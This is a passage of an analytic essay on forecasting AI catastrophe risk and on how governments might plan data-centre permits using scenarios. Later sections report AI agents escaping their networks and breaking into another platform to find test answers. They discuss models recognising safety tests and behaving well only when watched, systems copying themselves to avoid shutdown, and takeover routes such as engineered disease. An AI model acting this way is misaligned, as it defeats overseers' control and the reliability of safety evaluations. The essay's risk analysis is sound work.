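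Some short-range questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress on four tests. On average, the superforecasters had given the progress that occurred a 9.7% probability, and the experts 24.6%. But across all 38 settled questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate people were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers another group, three-quarters of whom gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research were mostly right. Worried people can evidently forecast AI progress well, but this doesn't show that they are right about its consequences.

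In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't. After eight weeks, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two groups could explain each other's arguments well, and both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found that will be settled by 2030 should close only about 5% of the gap between them.

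Other estimates are very different. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a 2023 survey of AI researchers with the audience at a Harvard event. The researchers' median for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%, and their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. The audience's median was about 50%, but people who attend an event on existential risk are likely to be worried already. Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, but his estimate includes severe misuse and the breakdown of social systems.

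The newest expert forecasts, from May and June 2026, are the most useful for planners because they vary by scenario. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe (defined as in the tournament) by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Experts and superforecasters were much closer to each other on smaller disasters, giving 62% and 70% chances respectively that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

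### The government's version of the decision

A government looking at the same data centres has a different decision to make:

> By 30 June 2027, should the government permit private AI data centres of more than 1 GW, limit them, or pay for capacity of its own?

Growth in demand is no longer the most important uncertainty, because it affects how many companies apply for permits but not whether the systems inside the buildings are safe. The first axis could instead be how hard advanced AI is to control, and the second how far countries cooperate. The table gives an illustrative best choice for each combination.

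| Control is | Cooperation is | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| easy | strong | Permit, under shared safety standards |
| easy | weak | Permit, and fund some public capacity so as not to depend on other countries |
| hard | strong | Limit, together with the other countries |
| hard | weak | Limit the riskiest uses at home, fund safety research and backups, and try to restart talks |

In the last case, no choice is good. If one country limits data centres without others doing the same, they may just move abroad and still endanger its people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore argues that stopping the race would take "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments".

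Officials would struggle to test that proposal with the UK's five published scenarios. "Take-Off" combines very poor security with very poor cooperation, and "Augmented Growth" combines good security with good cooperation, but none combines poor security with strong cooperation. This is partly because the UK team scores security by whether AI is under control in 2030, which already includes the effect of any treaty. A government considering a treaty needs an axis for how hard the technical problem is, to see what the treaty would add.

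The United States and China each determine much of what happens on the second axis themselves, so for that axis, each country's planners should include only the other country's response in their scenarios.

A government also cannot judge these uncertainties one at a time. Katzke points out that slow progress generally looks safer than fast progress, but if AI turns out to be easy to control, people might prefer to have its benefits sooner.

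A staged permit is the nearest equivalent to the developer's option C. The government would approve 2 GW now and another 4 GW only if the systems running on the first 2 GW proved safe. Like option C, it is a good choice only if reliable information arrives before the next decision.

### Why the warning may fail

If the developer misjudges demand, it can lose up to $40 billion, and other companies will learn from its mistake. But after a permanent loss of control, nobody can revisit the decision. Granting permission in stages helps only if the dangerous step comes late enough for somebody to observe the earlier steps.

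Experts disagree about how fast AI would advance once it matches people at key mental tasks, and Sarma and colleagues describe three views. Some researchers expect each improvement to have visible effects before the next one arrives, which would give governments years to respond. Others think AI could automate AI research and compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold progress back for a decade or more. A staged permit would work well if the first or third view is right, but could fail completely if the second is.

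Waiting provides little evidence about rare events. If the true risk of catastrophe were 1% a year, the world would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years safely. If the risk were 0.01% a year, the chance would be 99.9%. Ten safe years are therefore almost as likely under the higher risk as under the lower one. There is no useful historical record either, because machines more capable than people have never existed.

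People also disagree about how AI could kill everyone. In the tournament teams' arguments that Hadshar lists, sceptics thought this would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. They also expected people to defend themselves and to keep AI away from critical systems. Others replied that AI might use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, that it might need to succeed only once, and that people would hand over critical systems because AI ran them more efficiently. A scenario writer has to choose one route, and a reader who finds that route absurd may wrongly dismiss the others too.

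Some of the early steps have already happened. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes a series of incidents since July 2026 in which AI agents went beyond the limits their developers had set. In one, OpenAI's agents escaped their own networks and broke into another company's platform while looking for the answers to a test. These cases make it harder to argue that AI systems will stay where people put them, but they provide much less evidence about whether a system could keep control of anything important once people tried to take it back.

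Safety tests are the obvious signposts, but their results can be misleading if AI systems recognise that they are being tested. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors its models' possible awareness of tests creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous. A safe system passes the test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one that doesn't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. A pass lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 2%. But if a dangerous system would recognise the test and behave well, it would also pass 95% of the time. A pass would then leave the chance of danger at 10%, although the planner may believe it is about 2%.

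Planners learn more from a safety test that an AI system fails than from one it passes. In the 2023 study, one of the strongest questions for 2030 was whether evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said such a discovery would worry them, and the worried group said years without one would reassure them. That reassurance should now be weaker, because evaluators could also find nothing if unsafe systems behave well only during tests. Planners can put more weight on incidents in real use, although in Take-Off even those look like isolated faults.

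### Three views of what scenarios can add

One view is that scenarios should replace probabilities, at least for risks like these, as they do in the UK set. The disagreement over extinction supports this view, since a planner who waited for experts to agree would never start. Planners don't need a probability to see that hospitals should be able to work without AI, but a government needs more than scenarios to decide whether to forbid a $60 billion data centre.

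A second view, held by Katzke, is that scenarios should supplement forecasts, because few strategies will work in every scenario. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to go further and estimate how the risk would change under different policies. The 2% and 10% estimates for slow and rapid progress are a start, but a government would learn more from two estimates for rapid progress, one with a limit on data centres and one without. This view is the strongest of the three for expensive decisions, provided officials use the whole range of estimates and don't treat the median as a measurement.

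A third view is that scenarios of catastrophe do harm. A detailed story like Take-Off can seem more likely than it is, for the same reason that the forecasters in Istanbul overrated an invasion followed by a diplomatic break. Such a story could also encourage the race it is meant to warn against. Convergence Analysis acknowledges that its scenario research might reveal faster routes to advanced AI, attract investment or intensify competition. It proposes to limit what it publishes and review the effects of its work.

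Scenarios can also reassure people too much. A reader may conclude that a danger in one of five scenarios has a 20% chance of happening, or may dismiss it as an outlier. The main account of Take-Off stops in 2030, and the possible threat to humanity's existence appears only in a short outlook to 2040. For the developer's board, too much reassurance is probably the greater danger, because none of the figures it uses to compare its contracts include harm to people outside the company.
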